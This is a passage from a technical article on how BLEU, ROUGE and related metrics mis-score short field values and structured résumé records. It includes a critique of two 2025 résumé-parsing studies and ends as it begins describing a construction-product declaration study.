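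| BLEU variant | NLTK 3.2 | NLTK 3.3 and 3.4 | NLTK 3.5 | NLTK 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level, no smoothing | 51.98 | 26.32 | 26.32 | 26.32 |
| Sentence-level, method 4 | 36.50 | 36.50 | 42.39 | 28.35 |
| Corpus-level, no smoothing | 26.04 | 26.04 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

The rankings changed too, though less dramatically. The model Astattgru beat CodeNN on corpus-level BLEU (27.11 against 26.04) but lost to it on the other five variants. Comparing scores from the original papers could have misled a reader more. Deepcom's paper reported 38.17 and Astattgru's 19.61, but Astattgru scored higher on every variant when Shi and colleagues tested both models on the same data. Some of the papers they reviewed had copied scores from earlier work and compared them with their own, although the earlier work used a different version of BLEU.

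Some evidence favours method 4. Five annotators rated 300 generated summaries from 0 to 4 for similarity in meaning to the reference. On single summaries, Kendall's correlation between BLEU and the ratings was 0.32 without smoothing, 0.47 with method 2 and 0.54 with method 4. Method 4 was also the best of the six variants on groups of up to 100 summaries. Shi and colleagues recommend it, which seems reasonable for code summaries. But the annotators could give partial credit for similar meaning, and there is much less room for partial credit with a start date or a surname. A method that ranks sentences well may still score "Ana" above "Ana Kovac".

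Commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to code changes, are closer to field values. Tao, Wang and colleagues collected 2.25 million of them for *On the Evaluation of Commit Message Generation Models* (2021) and found that more than 17% had fewer than five tokens. They compared three BLEU variants from earlier papers. B-Moses has no smoothing, B-Norm ignores case and uses smoothing method 2, and B-CC uses method 5.

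One of their examples has the reference "Fix merge conflicts" and the output "fix merge conflicts". B-Moses gives it 0, B-CC 25 and B-Norm 100. Both capitalization and smoothing affect these scores. If the output had begun with a capital F, B-Moses would still have given 0, because three words contain no 4-gram, and B-CC would have given 70. The 25 also depends on how NLTK averages precisions in method 5, since Chen and Cherry's formula gives 33 for the same pair. B-Norm can reach 100 on three tokens only because its script turns 0/0 into 1/1, which NLTK's version of the same rule doesn't do.

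The ranking of models also depended on the BLEU variant. On one dataset, NNGen, which copies the message of the most similar earlier change, came first under B-Moses with 3.04, against 1.74 for CoDiSum. Under B-Norm, CoDiSum led with 15.45, against 9.07 for NNGen. On another dataset, PtrGNCMsg scored higher than CommitGen under B-Moses and lower under B-Norm. Chen and Cherry, by contrast, found stable rankings, though B-Norm's treatment of capitals contributes to these reversals as well as its smoothing.

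Three experienced programmers then rated 100 messages for similarity of meaning. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.20 for B-Moses, 0.54 for B-CC and 0.62 for B-Norm. Tao and colleagues had deliberately picked messages on which the three variants disagreed strongly, so these figures are useful for comparing the variants but don't show how well any of them works on a typical message. They recommend B-Norm, whereas the study of code summaries recommends method 4, but neither study tested the other's recommended variant in quite the same form. *Evaluating Commit Message Generation* (2022) recommends replacing BLEU and its variants with Log-MNEXT for commit messages, while noting that BLEU was still the most popular choice.

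### Reporting the settings

Translation researchers had run into a milder form of the problem earlier. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) pointed out that people speak of "the" BLEU score although BLEU has several parameters, which papers often don't report. Switching between commonly used settings changed scores by as much as 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, mainly because researchers split and normalised the reference text differently before counting n-grams. Post wrote sacreBLEU so that researchers would no longer have to process the reference text themselves.

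The same step has a much larger effect on a short value. "2019-03" is one token if the tokenizer splits only at spaces and three if it also separates the hyphen. Under method 1, the correct date scores 0.18 as one token and 0.56 as three.

sacreBLEU prints a line of settings with each score. A typical one in the documentation of sacreBLEU includes `eff:no`, `tok:13a`, `smooth:exp` and the version number. The first of these says that `effective_order` is off, which makes no difference to the score of an ordinary translation test set. For a single correct job title of two words, changing it to `eff:yes` raises the score from 0 to 100.

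## A résumé record scored by overlap and by field

An evaluator can avoid most of these zeros by scoring the whole record as one text, because even a small record contains some 4-grams. The score then depends much less on smoothing, but it has other faults, which show up in a small constructed example. The reference has eleven tokens:

```
name Maria Gomez start 2021 end 2023 skills Python SQL Java
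```

The reference record has four fields: name, start year, end year and skills. The skills form a set, so any order is correct. The table shows the scores of five candidates against this reference. The first three contain errors and the last two are correct.

| Candidate | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Field accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year: start 2012 | 10/11 | 8/10 | 6/9 | 4/8 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 3/4 |
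| Wrong skill: JavaScript for Java | 10/11 | 9/10 | 8/9 | 7/8 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 3/4 |
| Swapped years: start 2023, end 2021 | 11/11 | 6/10 | 4/9 | 2/8 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 2/4 |
| Correct, skills in the order Java, Python, SQL | 11/11 | 8/10 | 6/9 | 5/8 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 4/4 |
| Correct, skills field moved to the front | 11/11 | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 4/4 |

All the candidates have eleven tokens, so the brevity penalty is 1 and ROUGE's precision and recall are equal. Each has some matching 4-grams, so BLEU needs no smoothing.

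In the record with the wrong year, 2012 is the fifth token. Two of the ten bigrams contain it, as do three of the nine trigrams and four of the eight 4-grams, and none of these match the reference. BLEU is therefore

$$\left(\frac{10}{11} \cdot \frac{8}{10} \cdot \frac{6}{9} \cdot \frac{4}{8}\right)^{1/4} = 0.70$$

### Wrong records that outscore correct ones

The record with the highest BLEU score in the table, 0.89, lists a skill Maria Gomez doesn't have. Both correct records score lower. Under ROUGE-L, all three wrong records score higher than the correct record that starts with the skills. ROUGE-1 gives both correct records 1.00, but it also gives 1.00 to the record with the swapped years.

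On a thousand résumés of this shape, a parser that always gets the last skill wrong would have a corpus-level BLEU score of 0.89, while one that makes no mistakes but always puts the skills first would have 0.81.

The wrong year and the wrong skill are both one-token errors, yet BLEU scores them 0.70 and 0.89. The difference comes entirely from their position. A token in the middle of the record belongs to ten n-grams of up to four tokens (1 + 2 + 3 + 4), but the last token belongs to only four. These are the BLEU scores for a single wrong token anywhere in the record:

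| Position of the wrong token | 1 or 11 | 2 or 10 | 3 or 9 | 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

A wrong skill thus lowers the score by 0.11 in last place and by 0.26 in first place, although the order of the skills means nothing. If the evaluator sorted the fields and the skills alphabetically, the start year would come last and Java would move to the middle. The record with the wrong year would then score 0.89 and the one with the wrong skill 0.70, the reverse of the scores in the first table. The size of an error does not affect any of the three metrics. Replacing 2021 with 2012, 1921 or "banana" gives the same scores.

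ROUGE-1 counts only how often each token occurs, so it ignores which field a value belongs to. In the record with the swapped years, the job ends two years before it begins, but all eleven tokens are present. The same would happen in a longer résumé if a parser attached each employer to the wrong job. BLEU and ROUGE-L fall when the years are swapped, but only because the token order changes, and they also fall when reordering is harmless.

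The longest common subsequence between the reference and the correct record with the skills first is the seven-token run from "name" to "2023". The four tokens of the skills field also match in order, but they don't count because they come before that run instead of after it. Lin illustrated this weakness with the sentence "the gunman police killed". Against the reference "police killed the gunman", ROUGE-L counts either "the gunman" or "police killed", but not both. If a parser moves a block of *b* tokens from one end of a *k*-token record to the other and no token repeats, ROUGE-L is the larger of *b*/*k* and (*k* − *b*)/*k*, so a correct record can lose up to half its score.

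Whether this happens also depends on line breaks. Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation*, the documentation of the widely used package rouge-score, describes two versions of ROUGE-L. `rougeL` ignores line breaks, while `rougeLsum` treats each line as a sentence, compares every reference line with every candidate line, and combines the matches. If each field is on its own line, the record with the skills first rises from 0.64 to 1.00 under `rougeLsum`. But the record with the swapped years also scores 1.00, because the reference line "start 2021" can match "start" in one candidate line and "2021" in another.

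BLEU can also be higher when a parser invents a value than when it omits one. If the candidate omits the end date and its label, the nine remaining tokens are all correct, but the brevity penalty is 0.80 and BLEU is 0.60. A candidate with an invented end year gets 0.70. ROUGE-1 is 0.90 for the omission and 0.91 for the invention. For most uses of a résumé database, a missing date is less harmful than a false one, because the user can tell that it's missing.

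### Credit for labels and long values

Suppose a parser gets every value wrong and returns "name John Smith start 2015 end 2018 skills Excel Word PowerPoint". The four field names still match, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 4/11, or 0.36. BLEU is 0 without smoothing, since no two matching words are next to each other.

BLEU loses this advantage if the evaluator scores the raw JSON and the tokenizer separates every punctuation mark:

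```
{"name": "Maria Gomez", "start": 2021, "end": 2023,
 "skills": ["Python", "SQL", "Java"]}
```

The record now has 40 tokens, and seven belong to values. With all seven wrong, the candidate still matches 33 of 40 unigrams, 26 of 39 bigrams, 19 of 38 trigrams and 12 of 37 4-grams. Its BLEU score is 0.55 and its field accuracy is zero. The matching 4-grams are sequences such as a comma, a quotation mark, the word "start" and another quotation mark.

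Real outputs show a similar gap. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on extracting JSON records from web pages. Their own small model, trained for the task, scored 0.89 for producing the right field names and 0.46 for the values. Its BLEU score on the whole JSON text was 0.58. For all four models, BLEU on the whole text was 0.11 to 0.18 higher than the value score. Labels and punctuation probably account for part of this gap, but we can't tell how much, because the value score uses sentence-level BLEU for text values, which underrates short correct ones.

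The same study avoids this problem with a check by hand, in which three of the researchers compared 100 records written by GPT-5-nano with the source pages. They changed 272 of the 858 values, almost a third, even though every record had passed an automatic check of its structure. The field names scored 0.96 against the corrected records. A metric that rewards correct field names therefore rewards something current models rarely get wrong.

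Overlap also weights each field in proportion to its length. In the example, the skills have three value tokens and each date has one. Seven more correct skills would raise the BLEU score of the record with the wrong year from 0.70 to 0.84, even though the year would still be wrong.

The effect is much stronger with free text. Suppose the record also has a "description" field with a 60-word account of the job, bringing the total to 72 tokens. A parser that copies the description correctly but gets both years wrong scores 0.94 on BLEU and 0.97 on ROUGE-1, though only three of the five fields are correct. Another parser gets both years right but rewords the description, so that only 30 of its 60 words match. Its ROUGE-1 score is 42/72, or 0.58. The rewording lowers the ROUGE-1 score 30 times as much as one wrong year does, even if it preserves the meaning.

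### What ROUGE software removes before counting

So far the values have contained only plain English letters and digits. With other characters, the result depends on the tokenizer, and rouge-score's default tokenizer discards many of them. Hugging Face's `evaluate` library uses Google's rouge-score package and, by default, the same tokenizer. TorchMetrics, another popular library, has its own code, but Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score* says that it should imitate rouge-score and that it replaces non-alphanumeric characters with spaces.

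The rule itself takes one line. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmeval.metrics.rouge*, which its developers adapted from TorchMetrics, contains it in this form for text that it splits at spaces:

```
text = re.sub(r'[^a-z0-9]+', ' ', text.lower())
```

The code converts the text to lower case and then replaces everything except the letters a to z and the digits with spaces. Applied to typical résumé values, it has these results:

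| Value | Tokens that remain |
|---|---|
| C, C++ or C# | c |
| .NET | net |
| Node.js | node, js |
| 2021-03 | 2021, 03 |
| Gómez | g, mez |
| Ján or Jón | j, n |
| Мария | none |

C, C++ and C# are different programming languages. If the reference lists C++ and the parser returns C#, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 1.00. If the reference lists all three, a parser that returns "C" three times also scores 1.00 on both.

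The tokenizer removes accented letters and splits words where they were, so "María Gómez" becomes the four tokens "mar", "a", "g" and "mez". None of these occurs in "Maria Gomez", so a parser that drops the accents scores 0 on the name, the same as if it had returned a different person's name. Ján and Jón are different names, but both become "j" and "n" and are scored as identical.

ROUGE-1 ignores token order, which sometimes helps with dates. "2021-03" and "03/2021" contain the same two tokens, so ROUGE-1 correctly treats them as equal. But it also treats "2021-03-04" and "2021-04-03" as equal, though they are a month apart.

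The default tokenizer drops text in non-Latin scripts. In *CrisiLangs*, Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026) evaluated emergency warnings in five languages and found that it kept only about 2% of the Bulgarian reference tokens and 5% of the Greek ones. The tokens it kept were digits and names in Latin letters. They replaced it with a tokenizer that handles all of Unicode. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) also reports zero or near-zero scores for non-Latin scripts when the user doesn't supply a tokenizer. The PyPI page for *紅 (kurenai)*, a package that solves the problem for Japanese, gives an example in which rouge-score returns 0.0 for two identical Japanese strings.

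The fault is easier to miss in a résumé record than in a whole summary, where the score is near zero. Suppose a Bulgarian applicant's record has English field names, dates in digits, skills such as Python and SQL, and a name in Cyrillic. Only the name is dropped, from both the reference and the candidate. ROUGE then compares the other nine tokens, so the score is the same whether the parser got the name right, got it wrong or left it empty. If the evaluator scores the name field separately, a correct name gets 0.

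### Stemming

ROUGE packages can also reduce words to their stems before comparing them. They use the Porter stemmer, a set of rules for removing English suffixes. Google's examples are plurals and the endings "ing", "ion" and "ment". OpenMMLab's code stems only tokens longer than three characters.

For some values this is what an evaluator would want. "Unit test" and "unit testing" are the same skill, and stemming makes them match. But it also removes distinctions that matter in a résumé:

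- "Manager" and "management" both become "manag", so a product manager matches someone who studied product management.
- "Accountant" and "accounting" both become "account".
- The surname Williams becomes the same token as the first name William.
- "Internal" becomes "intern". The job titles "audit intern" and "internal audit" therefore get a ROUGE-1 score of 1.00. ROUGE-L gives them 0.50 because the order differs.

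Stemming doesn't change years, and Java and JavaScript remain different tokens. Its effect is largest on job titles, degrees and some names.

In Lin's tests, stemming barely changed how well ROUGE agreed with human judgments of single-document summaries, but it does raise the scores themselves. In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) measured this effect on news summaries made of each article's first three sentences. Stemming added 1.68 points to ROUGE-1 on a 100-point scale, while the average gap between the five best models on the same dataset was 0.50 points. Grusky suspects that about half of published ROUGE scores use stemming, but only 5% of the 2,834 papers he reviewed listed their ROUGE settings.

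The defaults make this confusion more likely. Stemming is off by default in Hugging Face's library and TorchMetrics, but both usage examples in Google's documentation turn it on. *AgenticIE* (2025), a study of extracting fields from product declarations, also used rouge-score with stemming on.

ROUGE scores also differ between packages. Google designed rouge-score to reproduce the scores of Lin's original program, and its ROUGE-1 scores matched on all of Grusky's roughly 13,000 test summaries without stemming, but differed on 14% of them with stemming.

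The original ROUGE program could also remove common words before counting, which helped with some summaries. Google's documentation says the program's list of about 600 words included numbers and the names of days and months. Using this option on résumés would be a mistake, because it could delete part of a start date before the date is compared with the reference. rouge-score leaves the option out.

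### The same records one field at a time

Many of these problems come from treating the record as a single text. The evaluator can instead leave out the field names, compare each value only with the reference value for the same field, and average the four results. The next table shows the resulting scores for the five candidates. The BLEU scores use sacreBLEU's `effective_order` option so that correct short values get full marks.

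| Candidate | BLEU by field | ROUGE-1 by field | ROUGE-L by field | Field accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wrong skill | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Swapped years | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correct, skills reordered | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Correct, skills field first | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A field's position and relative length no longer affect the score. Field names earn no credit, so a record with only wrong values scores 0 if those values share no tokens with the correct ones. The swapped years now count as two errors under every metric, because 2023 doesn't match the reference value for the start year. For these five records, ROUGE-1 by field differs from field accuracy only in giving partial credit for the wrong skill.

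BLEU and ROUGE-L both compare the list as a sequence, so the order of the skills still affects their scores. ROUGE-L gives the correct but reordered list the same score as the list with JavaScript. Sorting the skills first would fix this case, but rules for matching lists raise other questions.

Near misses are a more stubborn problem. The wrong year in the example gets no credit only because the whole value is one token. Most names and many dates have at least two. Suppose the reference name is "Maria Gomez" and the reference start date is "March 2021":

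| Parser's output | What is wrong with it | ROUGE-1 for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Lopez | A different person | 0.50 |
| M. Gomez | An abbreviated first name | 0.50 |
| March 2012 | Nine years too early | 0.50 |
| 2021-03 | Nothing except the format | 0.50 |

Someone who sees only the 0.50 can't tell whether the parser made a serious error or wrote the right date in a different format. Scoring each field separately doesn't help, because the ambiguity is within the value. It also doesn't fix the tokenizer's faults, so C# still matches C++.

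Brach and colleagues recommend reporting exact match beside BLEU for text values, after removing differences in capitals, spacing and surrounding punctuation. They treat BLEU as a rough upper bound on the quality of the values and exact match as a lower bound. This works for near misses, which get some credit from BLEU and none from exact match, but it doesn't hold for every version of BLEU. With NLTK's method 1, the correct skill "Python" gets a BLEU score of 0.18 and an exact match score of 1.

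## Two résumé-parsing studies that reported BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU and ROUGE remain among the most common metrics in language research. Yang and colleagues surveyed 14,171 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 2,384 used BLEU, 1,838 used ROUGE and 701 used exact match. In the survey's first version, which appeared in January 2026 as *Order in the Evaluation Court*, they wrote that researchers widely use such metrics "without empirical justification". For a later version, they checked 50 papers by hand and found that researchers had stated what BLEU was supposed to measure in only 12% of cases, and what ROUGE was in 11%.

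The survey covers text generation, not extraction in particular. Two 2025 studies by a team at MSA University in Egypt and Qatar University used both metrics to score résumé records, and their results are hard to interpret.

*Augmented Fine-Tuned LLMs for Enhanced Recruitment Automation* (Younes, Walid and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, makes language models better at turning résumés into JSON. The team took 2,400 résumés in 24 professions from Kaggle, a dataset-sharing website. They used DeepSeek, a language model with 236 billion parameters, to convert each résumé into a record with seven fields: name, email, phone, skills, experience, education and department. They then added synthetic résumés in the same format, standardised dates and skill names, and set aside 10% of the data for testing.

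The references are therefore DeepSeek's answers. Younes and colleagues don't describe people checking them, so a high score shows agreement with DeepSeek, which may be wrong.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-4 and Gemma 2, four much smaller models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They describe 200 training steps with 8 examples each, which is at most 1,600 examples, less than one pass through the training data.

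### "Exact match" and "F1" with unusual definitions

Younes and colleagues reported four scores and gave a formula for each, which many researchers don't do. Without the formulas, a reader would almost certainly misunderstand two of the scores.

Their "exact match" is the average Levenshtein ratio over the fields. This ratio measures how similar two strings of characters are. They don't name the software they used, but the definition in RapidFuzz's *Levenshtein module*, part of a popular library, is

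$$\text{ratio}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{|a| + |b|}$$

where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the strings and $d$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions and deletions that turn one into the other. To turn 2021 into 2012, for example, delete the final 1 and insert a 1 after the 0. That takes two edits, and the strings have eight characters in total, so the ratio is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. (Another common version counts replacing a character as one edit and divides by the longer length, which gives 0.50.)

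| Reference | Parser's output | Levenshtein ratio | True exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| maria.gomez@example.com | maria.gomes@example.com | 0.96 | 0 |
| Maria Gomez | Maria Lopez | 0.82 | 0 |
| 2021 | 2012 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Java | JavaScript | 0.57 | 0 |
| March 2021 | 2021-03 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Maria Gomez | John Smith | 0.19 | 0 |

An email address with one wrong letter scores 0.96, although a message sent to it won't reach the applicant. A correct date in a different format from the reference scores lower than a date with the wrong year.

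An average of 82% could mean that 82% of the values are identical to the reference and the rest share no characters with it, or that no value is identical and each is 82% similar. The exact-match score could be far lower than the average ratio but can't be higher, because every identical value contributes 1 and no other value contributes less than 0.

For extracted records, F1 normally combines the precision and recall of the values. Younes and colleagues instead used Sentence-BERT, a type of model that turns a text into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Its training places texts with similar meanings close together. They flattened the reference record and the candidate record into plain text, computed the embeddings *u* and *v*, and took the cosine of the angle between them:

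$$\text{"F1"} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It measures neither precision nor recall, although the abstract presents the best score, 90.62%, as a sign of exceptional precision and recall.

This kind of similarity is useful for recognising that "software developer" and "programmer" mean nearly the same thing, but much less useful for dates. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) reports that 13 embedding models averaged 54% accuracy on retrieval that depended on numerical details, where guessing would give 50%. On four-digit whole numbers, which is what years are, they did no better than guessing. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that for 19 of 24 models, the similarity between numbers depended more on how they were written than on their size.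 Younes and colleagues don't say which Sentence-BERT model they used, so these results may not carry over exactly. But a record with one wrong year among a few hundred correct words would probably have a cosine very close to 1.

The other two scores are closer to their usual definitions. "ROUGE" is the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L with stemming, and BLEU is NLTK's sentence-level version with smoothing method 4. Method 4 treats short values oddly. This matters little if both scores apply to the whole flattened record, as the formulas suggest, but it could matter a lot if the team scored each field separately.

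None of the four scores is field accuracy.

### Higher BLEU, lower "F1"

The table shows each model's scores before and after fine-tuning, in percent.

| Model | "Exact match" | "F1" | BLEU | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 74.26 → 82.05 | 86.60 → 78.84 | 32.10 → 46.83 | 53.56 → 61.18 |
| Mistral | 74.25 → 80.13 | 87.02 → 72.19 | 32.74 → 45.48 | 55.36 → 63.06 |
| Phi-4 | 58.35 → 81.83 | 70.95 → 90.62 | 19.62 → 47.58 | 36.20 → 69.95 |
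| Gemma 2 | 75.89 → 81.50 | 87.40 → 75.66 | 26.66 → 46.06 | 55.23 → 63.90 |

Fine-tuning raised BLEU, ROUGE and "exact match" for all four models. It raised "F1" only for Phi-4 and lowered it by 8 to 15 points for the others. A reader would conclude that fine-tuning had either greatly improved Mistral or seriously damaged it, depending on whether they looked only at BLEU or only at "F1".

Younes and colleagues acknowledge the decline and suggest that the base models, before fine-tuning, "overfit to general semantic patterns in the test set". This is hard to make sense of, since nobody had trained the base models to reproduce DeepSeek's records. They attribute Phi-4's rise in BLEU to more fluent text, but fluency matters little for fields such as phone numbers.

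The higher BLEU scores more likely arose because the models learned to imitate DeepSeek's format, though this is an inference. They had up to 1,600 of its records to learn from and could pick up its field names, its date format and how much of a job description it kept. Imitating these produces matching n-grams whether or not the facts are right.

The pattern in the table fits this explanation. Before fine-tuning, the models' BLEU scores were up to 13 points apart, and their "exact match" scores up to 18. Afterwards, both gaps were about 2 points. Phi-4, which had started far behind although it was the largest model, gained most on every metric. Perhaps it had been extracting reasonable values but returning them in a form that the scoring program couldn't use. The pattern would also appear if all four models had learned to parse résumés about equally well, so it isn't conclusive.

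Missing names may have contributed too. Younes and colleagues filled in a placeholder such as "John Doe" when a résumé had no name, which may have happened often. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Saba06huggingface/resume_dataset*, which seems to describe the same collection, the résumés are examples from livecareer.com, a résumé-writing website. In the preview of another apparent copy on Hugging Face, all ten résumés open with a job title or department instead of a name, and two have "Company Name" in place of an employer.

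Suppose a résumé has no name and the reference output says "John Doe". A base model that correctly leaves the name empty gets a Levenshtein ratio of 0 for that field, while a fine-tuned model that has learned to write "John Doe" gets 1. With seven fields, that difference adds 14.3 points to the fine-tuned model's score for the record. If half the test résumés had no name, the average would rise by about 7 points. The reported "exact match" gains for Llama, Mistral and Gemma were between 5.6 and 7.8 points, so this habit could account for nearly all of their improvement, even though a recruiter wouldn't want made-up names. Younes and colleagues say their scoring handled missing fields, which may have addressed the problem, but they refer to an "Algorithm 3" for the details and don't include it.

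The fall in "F1" is harder to explain. If fine-tuning had only taught the models DeepSeek's format, the embedding similarity between their records and the references should have risen too.

The drop in Mistral's cosine from 87.02 to 72.19 seems unlikely to come only from outputs that fine-tuning made unusable, for example by causing the model to stop halfway or repeat itself. If cosine was 0 on those outputs and stayed at its old average on the rest, 17% of outputs would have to be unusable. Those outputs would also get about 0 on "exact match", so the remaining records would have to average about 97% to give the reported 80.13, which seems too high.

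Another possible explanation is that the long fields got worse while the short ones improved. "Exact match" gives a phone number as much weight as an entire job history, but the job history affects the embedding of a whole record far more. But long fields also dominate BLEU and ROUGE when they are computed on whole records, and both scores rose. Many Sentence-BERT models also truncate their input to the first few hundred tokens, so "F1" may reflect only the beginning of a long record. This could explain why "F1" disagrees with the other scores, but not why it fell.

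If the base and fine-tuned "F1" scores of three models were swapped in the table, that would explain the puzzle. However, Younes and colleagues discuss the decline in their text and repeat the fine-tuned scores in their next study. We can't tell from the published averages which explanation is right.

### A better parser with a lower ROUGE score

Later in 2025 the same team combined three of the fine-tuned models into one system. Walid, Younes and colleagues (2025), in *MSLEF*, describe how it works. Phi-4, Gemma and Llama each parse the résumé, and the system then merges their answers:

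- For the name, email, phone number and department, the models vote. Phi-4's vote counts 3, Gemma's 2 and Llama's 1.
- A skill stays in the record if the models that list it have more than 3 of the 6 votes.
- If the models disagree about experience or education, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rereads the résumé and writes a combined version.

This time the data consisted of 2,400 Kaggle résumés and 1,000 synthetic ones, with 340 for testing. The team also introduced "recruitment similarity", a weighted average in which skills count for 35%, the email address and phone number for 15% each, and the other fields for the rest.

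| Score (%) | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | Phi-4 | MSLEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Exact match" | 82.1 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 85.8 |
| "F1" | 78.8 | 75.7 | 90.6 | 92.6 |
| BLEU | 46.8 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 49.8 |
| ROUGE | 61.2 | 63.9 | 70.0 | 67.7 |
| Recruitment similarity | 83.3 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 91.0 |
| ROUGE-L, experience only | 65.9 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 69.5 |
| ROUGE-L, education only | 69.4 | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.3 |

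The single models' first four scores match those in the earlier study after rounding, but the reported training settings differ. Walid and colleagues report three full passes through the data and a learning rate four times as high, so it isn't clear which settings produced these scores.

MSLEF improved on Phi-4 in everything except the overall ROUGE score, which fell by 2.3 points. Walid and colleagues attribute the drop to "stricter bullet splitting". Phi-4 sometimes merged two bullet points from a job description, and MSLEF separates them.

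Splitting merged bullets makes a record better without making it more similar to a reference, but it probably doesn't explain the drop. Suppose Phi-4 returns "Managed payroll Trained new staff" as one item, and MSLEF returns "Managed payroll" and "Trained new staff" as two. Once the record is flat text, both versions contain the same five words in the same order. The usual software ignores punctuation, so ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L are identical. Splitting could lower the score only if the scoring program added labels between the items or compared the lists item by item. Bullets also occur mainly in the job histories, where ROUGE-L rose by 2.8 points.

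The voting rule for skills may also have lowered MSLEF's ROUGE score. A skill needs more than 3 votes. Phi-4 has 3, and Gemma and Llama have 3 between them, so MSLEF keeps a skill only if Phi-4 and at least one other model list it. It therefore leaves out correct skills that Phi-4 missed or that only Phi-4 found, and each omitted skill that is in the reference lowers ROUGE's recall.

But Walid and colleagues also report "100% skill extraction" without defining it. If this means MSLEF found every skill in the references, the rule can't have dropped any of them. Phi-4 must then have found them all too, so the ensemble's advantage on skills would come from removing wrong ones. A list of the skills each system returned would show which account is correct.

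The gain in "exact match" is just as hard to convert into a number of errors. Seven fields in each of 340 résumés make 2,380 comparisons, so a rise of 4 points could mean that 95 completely wrong values became right, or that every value became slightly more similar to the reference. Walid and colleagues say that the gain in "F1" over Phi-4 removes about 21% of the remaining error. The arithmetic is right, since 2 is 21% of 9.4, but this "error" is how far a cosine similarity falls below 1, so the parser may not have made 21% fewer mistakes.

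Recruitment similarity comes closest to what an employer needs, because it gives more weight to the fields that recruiters use most. It still gives partial credit within each field, so the email address with one wrong letter would lose almost nothing under the Levenshtein version. The score also depends on the weights. Walid and colleagues found that raising the weight of skills from 20% to 35% added 2 to 3 points, which implies that skills scored roughly 13 to 20 points higher than the fields that lost weight. The study gives almost no other results for single fields, apart from experience and education.

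### What a recruiter could learn from these scores

The studies give some useful information to a recruiter deciding whether to let one of these parsers fill an applicant database. Fine-tuned models small enough to run on a company's own computers produce records much more like DeepSeek's than the base models do. The ensemble's records are even closer on most measures.

MSLEF's average ratio is 85.8%, so at least 14.2% of its values, or about one field per résumé, differ from the reference by at least one character. The difference may be a missing comma in a job description or a phone number that doesn't work.

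The recruiter most needs to know whether the phone numbers work, and the scores don't show this. They also don't show how often a start date is wrong, whether the parser invents skills, or which of the four models is best at any of the short fields. Walid and colleagues state that error rates on unusual layouts fell by more than a third, but they don't report the rates.

Errors in DeepSeek's references add further uncertainty. Suppose DeepSeek gets 90% of the fields right and a parser's output matches DeepSeek's on 80%. If the parser repeats all of DeepSeek's mistakes, only 70% of its fields are correct. If its output differs wherever DeepSeek is wrong, and is right in those fields, 90% are correct. Fine-tuning on DeepSeek's records makes repeated mistakes more likely, because the model may learn them along with the format. DeepSeek may well get more than 90% of names and phone numbers right,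 but one reason not to assume so is that Brach and colleagues had to correct almost a third of the values when they checked GPT-5-nano's web-page records.

The team could settle most of this by publishing the test résumés, DeepSeek's references, the scoring program, and the raw outputs of the base models, the fine-tuned models and MSLEF. Walid and colleagues list an open benchmark dataset and a reproducible test harness among their contributions, but their text doesn't say where to find them.

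Anyone with these files could compute true exact match for each field in an afternoon, after converting dates to a common format and removing placeholders. This would show how much of the gain from fine-tuning came from conventions such as "John Doe". Reading the Mistral outputs with the lowest cosine similarities would probably explain the fall in "F1".

Someone would also have to check the references against the résumés to find out whether the parsers are correct. Such work is feasible, since Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs*, trained a résumé parser on human-verified labels and compared its output field by field. Checking the 2,380 values in the test set would take about 40 hours at one minute each, although long job histories would take more time. With 340 résumés, the accuracy for a single field such as the phone number would have a margin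 of error of about 4 percentage points if it were near 85%. If the fine-tuned models still beat the base models on phone numbers, employers and dates after these corrections, fine-tuning has improved their parsing and not just their ability to imitate DeepSeek.

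## Construction-product declarations scored by exact match, BLEU and ROUGE

*AgenticIE* (2025), the study of product declarations that used ROUGE with stemming, reports exact match, BLEU and ROUGE for the same outputs, so readers can compare its overlap scores with the share of correct values. The résumé studies don't allow this comparison because they didn't report true exact match.

EU rules require manufacturers of construction products to publish a declaration of performance, which lists properties such as fire resistance and insulation. Layout and wording vary a lot between manufacturers. The AgenticIE team collected 80 of these documents and annotated them by hand. The fractions in their results suggest that about 52 are in German and 28 in English. Each record has 12 main fields, including the declaration number, the manufacturer, the intended use, the relevant technical standard and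 the signature.

The team's system is an agent, meaning a language model that works in a loop and chooses a tool at each step. Its tools can read scanned pages, detect the language, extract the fields, check them against the document and translate them. The two baselines were OpenAI's GPT-4o, given the document's text, and GPT-4o-V, the same model given images of the pages. Users could ask for the record in German or English, regardless of the document's language.

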